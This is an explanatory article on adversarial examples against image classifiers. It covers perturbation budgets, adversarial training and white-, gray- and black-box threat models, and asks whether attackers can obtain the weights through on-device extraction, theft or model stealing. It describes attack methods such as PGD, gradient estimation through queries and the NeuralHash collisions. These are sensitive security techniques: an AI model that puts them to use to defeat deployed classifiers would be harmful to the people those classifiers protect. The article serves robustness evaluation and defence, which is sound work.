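# Threat models for robust image classifiers when the attacker has the model weights

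## Adversarial examples, robust classifiers and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "German shepherd". Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They do well on ordinary photographs, but small deliberate changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them output the wrong class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective general method for attacking neural networks. Researchers have proposed many defences since, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that others soon showed the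 tests behind most of them to be incorrect or incomplete. People call a classifier "robust" when it resists altered images, but the word means little without knowing how large the alterations were and what knowledge and resources the attacker had.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research runs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the usual kind of layer, which turns the incoming list $h$ into a new list $h'$:

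$$h' = \max(0,\; W h + b)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$. It uses $W$ to form weighted sums of its inputs, adds the matching entry of $b$ to each sum, and takes the maximum with zero, which sets negative results to zero. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

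The matrices and vectors are the weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterward. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) can therefore compute the output for any image on their own machine, as often as they like. They can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

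### The adversarial example and its budget

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network outputs on image $x$, and $y$ for the true class. An adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. Three common norms are ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels; ℓ2, which is the Euclidean length of the change; and ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value.

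A common choice is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each of a pixel's three colour values change by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, while a value of 252 can go down to 244 but only up to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. On a 0–1 scale, this budget is about 0.031, and many papers write it that way. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others. With whole-number values, that allows up to 17 choices per value and roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one image, far too many to try exhaustively.

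The budget is a crude proxy for the idea that the picture still shows the same thing. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited", but defend them because they are well defined and because a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A classifier that withstands every attack within the budget may still fail against those attackers. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled a face recognition system. Frames like these change a small region by far more than 8 steps, so a result at ε = 8/255 gives no information about them.

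Two percentages summarise a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after the attacks used in the test. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration normally counts as wrong in both, since δ = 0 lies inside every budget. (Definitions vary a little here: some papers call an altered image adversarial only if the classifier got the original right.)

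Robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted δ fools the classifier. An attack may miss a δ that works, so the measured figure, unlike clean accuracy, is always at or above the true one. Adding another attack to the test can lower the figure but never raise it. The choice of attacks therefore matters a great deal, whether the tester runs a fixed set such as AutoAttack or builds a new one. A certificate is a different kind of evidence because it proves that no permitted change alters the output on a given image.

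### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss $L$ small on average over pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the objective in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

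With the weights fixed, the attacker looks for the permitted δ that raises the loss most (the maximum). The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst loss over the images, and the trainer chooses weights that keep the average low (the minimum). In practice, the two steps alternate. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the attack, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss within the budget. The attack has to start again for each batch because the weights have changed.

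If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. But PGD finds only a local maximum, a point where small steps no longer raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

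Madry et al. (2018) used adversarial training to produce a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with the weights. They circumvented six completely and one partially. Their attacks on adversarial training reduced accuracy to 47% with ε = 0.031, which did not refute the original claim.

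This defence has a comparatively good record, but it still fails on more than half of the test images. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, and training takes more computing time because every step includes an attack. Training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other norms.

Many other defences leave the classifier's weights unchanged and add a component to the system. Some preprocess the image to try to remove δ, and others add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. For these defences, "the attacker has the weights" is ambiguous, because an attacker might have the classifier's weights but know nothing about the added component.

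### Goal, capability and knowledge

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on classifiers by the same three properties, and also by whether they happen during training or deployment.

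The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues divides attackers' goals into three groups: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. Adversarial examples are integrity violations at deployment, which the taxonomy calls evasion attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defence looks better when tested against them. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many near-identical classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is hardly a meaningful failure there. They add that robustness against untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

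Two of the six capabilities in the taxonomy concern evasion directly. They are control over the test images, which the budget limits, and query access, which is the ability to submit images and see the output. The other four are control over the training data, its labels, the source code and the model. Model control is the ability to *change* the deployed weights, for instance to plant a hidden trigger, and is easy to confuse with having a copy of them. An attacker with only a copy can use it to compute gradients but cannot change the deployed system.

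For knowledge, the taxonomy gives three levels:

- **White-box:** full knowledge of the system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training). The passage on evasion attacks names the architecture and parameters, that is, the weights.
- **Black-box:** minimal knowledge or none, perhaps with query access.
- **Gray-box:** anything in between, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data.

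The last example classifies an attacker who has all the classifier's weights as gray-box because they lack the training set. This distinction is unhelpful for judging a deployed classifier, since computing a gradient on a given image requires the weights but not the training data. It is more useful to classify attacks by whether the attacker has the weights and knows the defence. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can only query the classifier or use a substitute, called a surrogate model, to find adversarial examples that may also fool the target.

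### The same words for different attackers

Papers do not keep to any one scheme, and the differences are large enough to change the meaning of a result.

"White-box" is the most consistently used of the terms, though a white-box attacker may still not know everything. Athalye and colleagues give theirs the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the random draws made at test time. If a defence shifts each image by a random amount before classifying it, the attacker knows the distribution of shifts but not which shift the next image will get. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because a random draw is easy to replace and queries reveal nothing useful about it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) withholds more from its "white-box" attacker, who has the weights and the algorithm but not the key that controls how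 the defence transforms the image, and so has to attack with a key of their own. Results obtained this way hold only while the defence's key stays secret.

The meaning of "black-box" varies widely between papers. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that compress and decompress each image before the classifier sees it. Its black-box attacker doesn't know that the defence exists but may use the gradients of the classifier behind it, which in practice means having the classifier's weights. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses "gray-box" for the same attacker, who has the architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the defence. *BlurNet* (2019) uses "black box" for nearly the reverse case, where the attacker knows about the defence but lacks the network's parameters. The black-box attacker in *Divided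 We Fall* (2025) knows neither the model nor whether any defence is present.

Räber and colleagues (2025) cite Carlini and Wagner (2017) for their three levels of attacker knowledge, but the two papers use "black-box" for different attackers. Carlini and Wagner call the levels zero, limited and perfect knowledge. Where they write "black-box", they mean limited knowledge, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and how its developers trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector.

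The term "gray-box" has no fixed meaning. Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who can run the defence and see its output but cannot compute gradients through it. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021), the gray-box attacker trains a similar defence and attacks it in combination with the original classifier. The label alone is therefore not enough to base a decision on, and readers have to find the passage that lists what the attacker had.

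### Access and tailoring

Much of this confusion arises because "white-box" is used to describe both whether the attacker has the weights and whether the attacker designed the attack for this particular defence. The NIST definition combines the two, since it is meant to cover adaptive attacks. Other works treat them separately. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) has one scale for knowledge of the classifier and another for knowledge of the detector. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) also lists "adaptive" and "non-adaptive" separately from white-, gray- and black-box access.

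It seems right to separate what the attacker knows from whether the attack is tailored to the defence, because knowledge allows a tailored attack but does not ensure one. A tester can have every weight, read the full description of the defence, and then run a standard attack with its default settings. This test would be white-box by most definitions, but it would show rather little about the classifier's robustness. All four combinations of full or limited knowledge with standard or tailored attacks occur in the literature.

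An attacker may have the classifier's weights but not tailor the attack to its defence. Räber and colleagues tested this case by compressing images with JPEG before passing them to ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. An attacker who had the classifier's gradients but did not know about the JPEG step reduced accuracy from 70.30% on clean images to 60.76% at ε = 8/255. Carlini and colleagues reject this kind of test as evidence of robustness, so the small drop alone does not show that JPEG is a strong defence. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they report that Carlini and Wagner regret not having said so in 2017.

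The same paper also tests attacks tailored to JPEG compression. Every attacker in the table below has the weights of ResNet50 and uses PGD with the same number of steps. The attacks differ in how they handle JPEG's rounding operations, which give no usable gradient.

| How the attack treats JPEG | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (attacker unaware) | 65.68% | 60.76% |
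| Computes gradients as if JPEG changed nothing | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Computes gradients through a smooth version of JPEG | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Computes gradients through a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% |

At the larger budget, the figure falls from about 61% to almost zero, even though the attacker has no more of the classifier's weights than before. The paper labels the attack that gives 5.19% white-box and the one that gives 0.24% gray-box. A white-box attacker could also run the gray-box attack, so the white-box figure for this defence should be 0.24% or lower.

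An attacker who lacks the weights can still tailor an attack to the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence by Grosse and colleagues that adds an "adversarial" class and trains the network to put altered images there. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made against the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network using its weights, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For an attacker without those weights, they prescribe training a substitute in the same way on separate data of similar size and quality, attacking it with full knowledge of its weights, and submitting the results to the real system. They report that this also broke the detectors they studied. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a variant for an attacker who can send queries. The attacker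 takes part of the original training data and replaces the labels with the defended classifier's outputs, so that the substitute learns the behaviour of the defence.

The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) doesn't need the weights, only the final class that the system outputs. It takes random steps along the border between the right class and a wrong one, and rejects steps that don't help. The attack isn't tailored to any particular defence, and it works on systems that don't reveal probabilities, which include most deployed systems.

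General-purpose attacks are more effective when the attacker has the weights. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against attackers who had its weights, and 64% against attackers who had to craft their examples on another network and transfer them. Both are correct robust accuracies for the same classifier at the same budget, but the 64% figure is useful only to an operator who has good reason to think attackers won't get the weights.

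## Deciding whether to assume that the attacker has the weights

Whether the 46% or the 64% figure applies to a classifier like the one from Mądry and colleagues depends on who could get a copy of its weights. Owners lose control of weights in four main ways. The product may ship with the model file inside it, someone may steal or leak the file, the owner may have built on a model that anyone can download, or an outsider may query the classifier and train a close copy on its outputs. These cases differ in what the attacker obtains and in how likely the owner is to notice.

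### Models that ship with the product

A classifier that runs on the device answers faster, works without a network connection and keeps the user's images private. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle and pedestrian detection among the uses. But the device has to hold the weights, and anyone who buys the device can examine it for as long as they like.

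In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020; USENIX Security 2021) measured how well Android apps protect their models, using 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They used a program to search each app for machine-learning libraries and model files, then judged from each file's randomness whether the developer had encrypted it. They counted only encryption as protection, because scrambling the text inside a model doesn't stop anyone from reusing it. They found 1,468 apps with models on the device, of which 602 (41%) stored them unprotected. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

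Next, the researchers ran 82 apps the program had marked as encrypted on their own phones. An app has to decrypt its model to use it, so they checked whether they could recover a readable copy at that point with ordinary tools. They were able to start the machine-learning feature in 29 apps and recovered models from 18. Some of the other 53 required a local phone number or bank account. The abstract gives the success rate as 66%, which *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats, but 18 of 29 is 62%. Neither figure describes encrypted apps in general, since the researchers picked the Chinese apps for popularity and variety and learned nothing about the 53 whose feature they couldn't start. However, they deliberately kept their tool simple and regard their results as a lower bound.

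A leak from one app often affects others, because vendors sell the same model to many companies. The 18 recovered models were used in 347 apps. One liveness detector, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph, was in 81. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection on the device, and no security-critical uses among the apps that relied on models on a server. At least in this sample, developers put the models that most needed to stay secret on users' devices.

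The newest count of Apple's own models, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), catalogued 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system images. It recovered 155 models in usable form from 855 compiled bundles, or 18%. That is well below the rate for Android apps, but the two studies looked at different file formats and different kinds of developer, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend. The catalogue also contains many duplicates. For example, 86 of the 102 files from Apple's television system had a counterpart on its other platforms. Models recovered from apps usually work. *NeuroDeX* reports that the tool DeMistify could run 82.73% of the models it was tried on.

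At least one recent case involves a protective image classifier. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), who work for the security company Skyld AI, extracted the model that an Android system service uses to detect sensitive images and showed that they could get images past it.

These counts cover phones and other consumer devices, so applying them to cameras and vehicles takes some inference. A car is harder to obtain than an app, but a determined attacker needs only one car to try to extract the weights.

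Owners can make extraction harder by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that other software on the device cannot read. Attackers then have to use other methods, such as measuring power use, timing or memory traffic, which can reveal the architecture and sometimes some or all of the weights. The survey *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 attacks of this kind. Only three had public code, and Nayan and colleagues got two of those to work, which suggests that protected hardware does make extraction harder. Many products can't easily use it, however. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models ran them on the graphics processor, which a trusted execution environment could not access efficiently.

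The owner of a model can detect almost nothing when an attacker extracts it from a device, because the extraction happens on the attacker's own hardware. Sun and colleagues point out that a vendor who licenses a model for offline use has no control over which devices run it and can hardly tell whether someone has stolen it. They contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked and heard back from five, one of which had been unaware that its models could leak. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes watermarking, which lets an owner recognise copies of its model. This helps against a competitor who puts the copy into a product, but not against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to prepare images, because the owner never has anything to inspect.

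Research on protecting on-device models has also concentrated on preventing copying. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers do. Half of the proposed defences address intellectual property theft.

### NeuralHash in August 2021

NeuralHash, a neural network shipped by Apple, became public while the press was covering it. In early August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among iCloud photos. The system used NeuralHash to reduce each image to a 96-bit number called a hash, which it could then compare with a database of hashes of known images. NeuralHash outputs a hash rather than a class, so clean accuracy and robust accuracy have no direct meaning for it. Its closest equivalent to an adversarial example is a collision, in which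 two different images produce the same hash.

In the middle of that month, a GitHub user named Asuhariet Ygvar published a Python reconstruction of the network and claimed to have derived it from earlier versions of iOS. A report quoted by OSNews dates the post to Tuesday, 17 August, while Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech* gives Wednesday. Schneier on Security (2021) noted that the network was "already in iOS 14.3". Within hours of the post, another user, Cory Cornelius, produced a collision. On 19 August, the computer-vision company Roboflow (2021) reported in *neuralhash collisions* that ImageNet contained two pairs of unaltered images with identical hashes, so some collisions occurred without an attacker.

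Apple replied that the published network was a generic version, not the final one for iCloud Photos. It also said it had never meant to keep this part of the system secret and had designed the whole system to allow for collisions. 9to5Mac added that outsiders lacked the database of hashes they would need to cause a false match in the live system.

The second part of Apple's answer is stronger because it relies on keeping the database secret, even if the network is known. The first part could have held only temporarily, since the final version would also have had to run on users' phones. The timing is the most useful detail for someone judging a classifier. The first collision came within hours of the publication, but the network had been on phones since before Apple announced the system, so nobody can say who else had already examined it.

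### Theft, public base models and copying through queries

An ordinary security failure can expose a model even if it runs only on the owner's servers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a facial recognition service whose misconfigured web server let anyone obtain its training data and code. A thief who takes the model file gets the exact weights, and may also find the training data and a description of the defence, which someone with the model on their phone would have to work out. The owner has some chance of noticing the theft, because servers keep logs and companies watch for intruders, but the owner of the facial recognition service learned of the fault from a third party.

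The attacker doesn't need to steal anything if the owner started from a public model. Many developers take a published network that someone else trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own images. If an owner deploys the public network unchanged, anyone can download the deployed weights. After fine-tuning, the attacker has the architecture and the starting weights but not the final ones. According to *NeuroDeX*, Huang and colleagues used this kind of knowledge against Android apps by comparing the apps' models with those on the public repository TensorFlow Hub. The owner can't detect the attacker's download because it looks like everyone else's.

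How much partial knowledge helps is less certain. Raff and colleagues cite work by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic settings, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But imperfect knowledge varies widely, and an attacker who has the public base model of a lightly fine-tuned network may do considerably better than 33%.

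An attacker can also train a substitute on the classifier's answers to queries, which researchers call model stealing or model extraction. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys the attacks and the defences, including defences that newer attacks have weakened. The substitute usually gives similar answers on most images, but it has its own weights, and its gradients only approximate the original's.

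Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model this way is worth the trouble, because the copy will be no better than the original. They suggest that the thief might as well build a model from scratch. That is a fair objection for a competitor who wants a product to sell, but an attacker who wants the target to make mistakes only needs a copy that shares enough of the target's weaknesses. The copy's overall quality matters less. A better reason for doubt is that Nayan and colleagues could reproduce three of the seven attacks of this type that they list.

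Copying through queries is also the most visible of the four if the classifier runs on the owner's server. The owner sees every request and can limit the number per customer, look for odd patterns or return less informative answers. Raff and colleagues recommend checking whether a customer's requests fit what the owner knows about that customer. None of this works for a classifier on a device, where the attacker can run unlimited images without the owner seeing them.

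### How far Kerckhoffs's principle carries over

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers have since applied his principle beyond ciphers. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, Liang, Pun and Lin (2026) use it to criticise an earlier test of a defence for image compression, in which the attacker knew the compression network but did not take the defence into account. They call this gray-box threat model "unrealistic and inconsistent with Kerckhoffs's principle". Their argument is strong for compression, because standards bodies publish the design of a compression format in full. The owner of a private classifier does not have to publish its design, so applying the principle to classifiers needs a separate argument.

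Kerckhoffs divides a system into a large part that may become public and a small part that must stay secret. A cipher key works well as the secret part because it is random, so knowing the cipher reveals nothing about it. A key is also easy to replace, and the old key is then of no use against new messages.

Weights make a poor secret key. They aren't random, since they come from training on data that outsiders may be able to collect for themselves, and every answer the classifier gives reveals a little about them. They are also expensive to produce. Sun and colleagues estimate that a stolen model could save a thief about $772,000 in development costs, most of it a year's salary for five engineers. Adversarial training raises the expense further, since it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Raff and colleagues. Replacing a leaked model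 may not end the threat. Two networks trained for the same task tend to share some of their adversarial examples, which is why surrogate models work, so the attacker can still use the old weights against the new classifier.

It therefore seems right to assume that the weights may become public, and to test how the classifier performs if they do. Some defences do contain something closer to a key, such as the random draws that Athalye and colleagues withhold from their attacker, or the secret key of the block-wise image transformation. An owner can change the block-wise key without collecting new data, although the classifier may need retraining to match it. But if the defence runs on a phone, the key is stored there too, and whoever extracts the weights can also look for it.

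The principle is a rule for designers, not a prediction about what attackers will do, so evidence that few attackers ever obtain weights doesn't refute it. But an owner should consider that evidence when deciding how much to give up for robustness.

### Do real attackers use the weights?

In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and other researchers from universities and industry make the best-known case against the usual threat models. They argue that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

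The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from its working phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The great majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades. They also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

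Apruzzese and colleagues explain this with economics, arguing that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works. They also stress that a classifier is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. They conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it only stops attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. But at the end of their presentation of the paper, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

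Later papers make similar claims about particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states flatly that a real attacker does not have white-box access to a deployed network intrusion detector. That may be true of a detector inside a company's network, which outsiders can't download or query, but it doesn't apply to a classifier in a phone. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger pipelines.

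Raff and colleagues turn the argument into a calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, $z$ the accuracy that a robust one gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an adversarial one $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, and that the robust classifier handles attacked images as well as any others. The two classifiers then cost the same when

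$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\right]$$

Writing $k = c_a/c_n$ for the ratio of the two costs and solving for $z$ gives

$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

If both errors are equally bad ($k=1$), this reduces to $z = pA$. With 95% accuracy and one adversarial input in a hundred, a robust classifier can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and few lose so little. For white-box evasion, Raff and colleagues set $p$ close to zero and rate the attack "Impractical", so almost no loss of accuracy is worth accepting. They add that someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, an intruder who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could more simply change the patient's record.

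However, the result depends heavily on $k$. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial errors can be orders of magnitude more harmful than ordinary ones. If $k$ is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to about 48 points. The acceptable loss is almost the same if only one input in a million is adversarial but the error is a million times as harmful. These figures are too generous to robust classifiers because they assume that such classifiers nearly always withstand attacks, and the network from Mądry and colleagues failed on more than half of the images under white-box attack. Even so, a rare attack can justify accepting a large loss if the attack is harmful enough.

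Treating $p$ as a fixed rate is also a problem, because people decide whether to attack based on what they stand to gain and the resources an attack would take. A rate observed across average companies is weak evidence about a system that one capable group has a strong reason to defeat. The incident record is also incomplete, since it contains only what someone recognised and reported. An attacker who prepares an image on a private copy of the model may need to submit it only once, and to the owner the result looks like an ordinary misclassification.

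The economic argument even supports the white-box assumption for some products. If attackers choose the cheapest method, the cost of getting the weights matters, and that cost was close to nothing for 602 of the apps in the study by Sun and colleagues. Raff and colleagues largely agree. They say that their ratings describe the average company, and they recommend robust models after a breach that exposed data or when the owner ships the model to users who might reverse-engineer it. The main remaining disagreement is about models that run only on a server.

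### Matching the assumption to the deployment

An owner always has the weights of their own classifier, so lack of access is never a reason to skip a white-box test. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* urges developers of on-device models to run one. Deciding whether to rely on the white-box figure is harder. An owner who wrongly assumes a white-box attacker may reject a usable classifier or give up clean accuracy unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is to deploy a classifier believing that it keeps 64% accuracy under attack when the real figure is 46% or lower. Where an error could injure someone, the second mistake is clearly worse, so the white-box figure is the one to use even for a model on a server.

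In the table, "gray-box" means that the attacker has the public starting weights and the architecture but not the final weights.

| Deployment | What the attacker can end up with | What the owner can detect | Access to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server only, privately trained | A substitute trained on query answers; the exact weights after a breach | Unusual queries; perhaps the breach | Black-box with queries for routine uses; white-box if one error could do serious harm |
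| On device, ordinary storage | The exact weights and any defence stored with them | Almost nothing | White-box |
| On device, protected hardware | The architecture and perhaps some or all of the weights; a substitute trained on unlimited queries | Almost nothing | White-box, since the protection may fail during the product's lifetime |
| Public base model, unchanged | The exact weights | Nothing | White-box |
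| Public base model, fine-tuned, server only | The starting weights, plus a substitute trained on query answers | Unusual queries, but not the download | Gray-box at least; white-box if one error could do serious harm |
| Public base model, fine-tuned, on device | The starting weights and usually the final ones | Almost nothing | White-box |

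## What the weights add to an attack

The weights mainly let an attacker compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once. An attacker without the gradient has to search for that direction among thousands of dimensions. For a linear classifier, the difference between the two attackers can be calculated exactly.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier computes one score from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10-sized image, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs "stop sign" if the score is positive:

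$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{3072}\,x_{3072} + b$$

Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 8/255. For simplicity, assume that every pixel value can move by ε without going below 0 or above 1.

An attacker who has the weights lowers each value with a positive weight by ε and raises each value with a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, so they add up:

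$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

An attacker without the weights might decide by coin toss whether to raise or lower each value. Most of the pushes then cancel out, and what is left typically grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

Both changes use the whole budget, but the random one moves the score about 55 times less, and half the time it moves it the wrong way. Repeating the coin tosses hardly helps, since the chance of reaching even half of the full 0.96 shift is below 1 in $10^{166}$. A stop sign with a score of 0.4 is therefore safe from random noise at this budget but not from an attacker who knows the weights. The ratio between the two effects grows with the size of the image and is about 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

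Even partial knowledge of the signs helps an attacker a lot. An attacker who guesses a share $q$ of them correctly moves the score by $(2q-1) \times 0.96$. If 60% are correct, the score moves by about 0.19, or 11 times the typical random movement. A surrogate model can therefore be useful even if its gradient agrees only loosely with the target's.

### From one step to PGD

In the linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights and is the same for every image. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, but near any one image the network behaves much like a linear classifier. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the same weighted sums above zero in every layer. As long as the same sums stay above zero, the logits are a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient describes how the logits change with the pixels. A larger change pushes some of the sums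 across zero, so the attacker has to compute the gradient again.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) ignores this problem and takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss for the true class.
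3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

As a formula, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

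where sgn gives the sign of each entry and Π, the projection, is the correction in step 5. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Take a red value that was originally 100 and starts at 103. If its derivative stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Restarting from new random points also helps the attacker. Their MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

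### The price of a gradient without the weights

A backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. It multiplies by each layer's matrix and drops the terms for units whose output was zero. One pass gives all 3,072 derivatives and takes roughly as long as running the network once or twice. It requires every matrix in the network, so an attacker who can only send queries can't do it.

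An attacker who sees only the output probabilities can estimate the derivatives one at a time. For value $i$, the attacker submits one image with that value slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the small change and $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Estimating one gradient this way takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, and imitating 20 steps of PGD takes 122,880. For the ImageNet photograph, one gradient takes about 301,000 queries and 20 steps take about six million. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes ZOO, an early black-box attack that estimates gradients in this way, one coordinate at a time.

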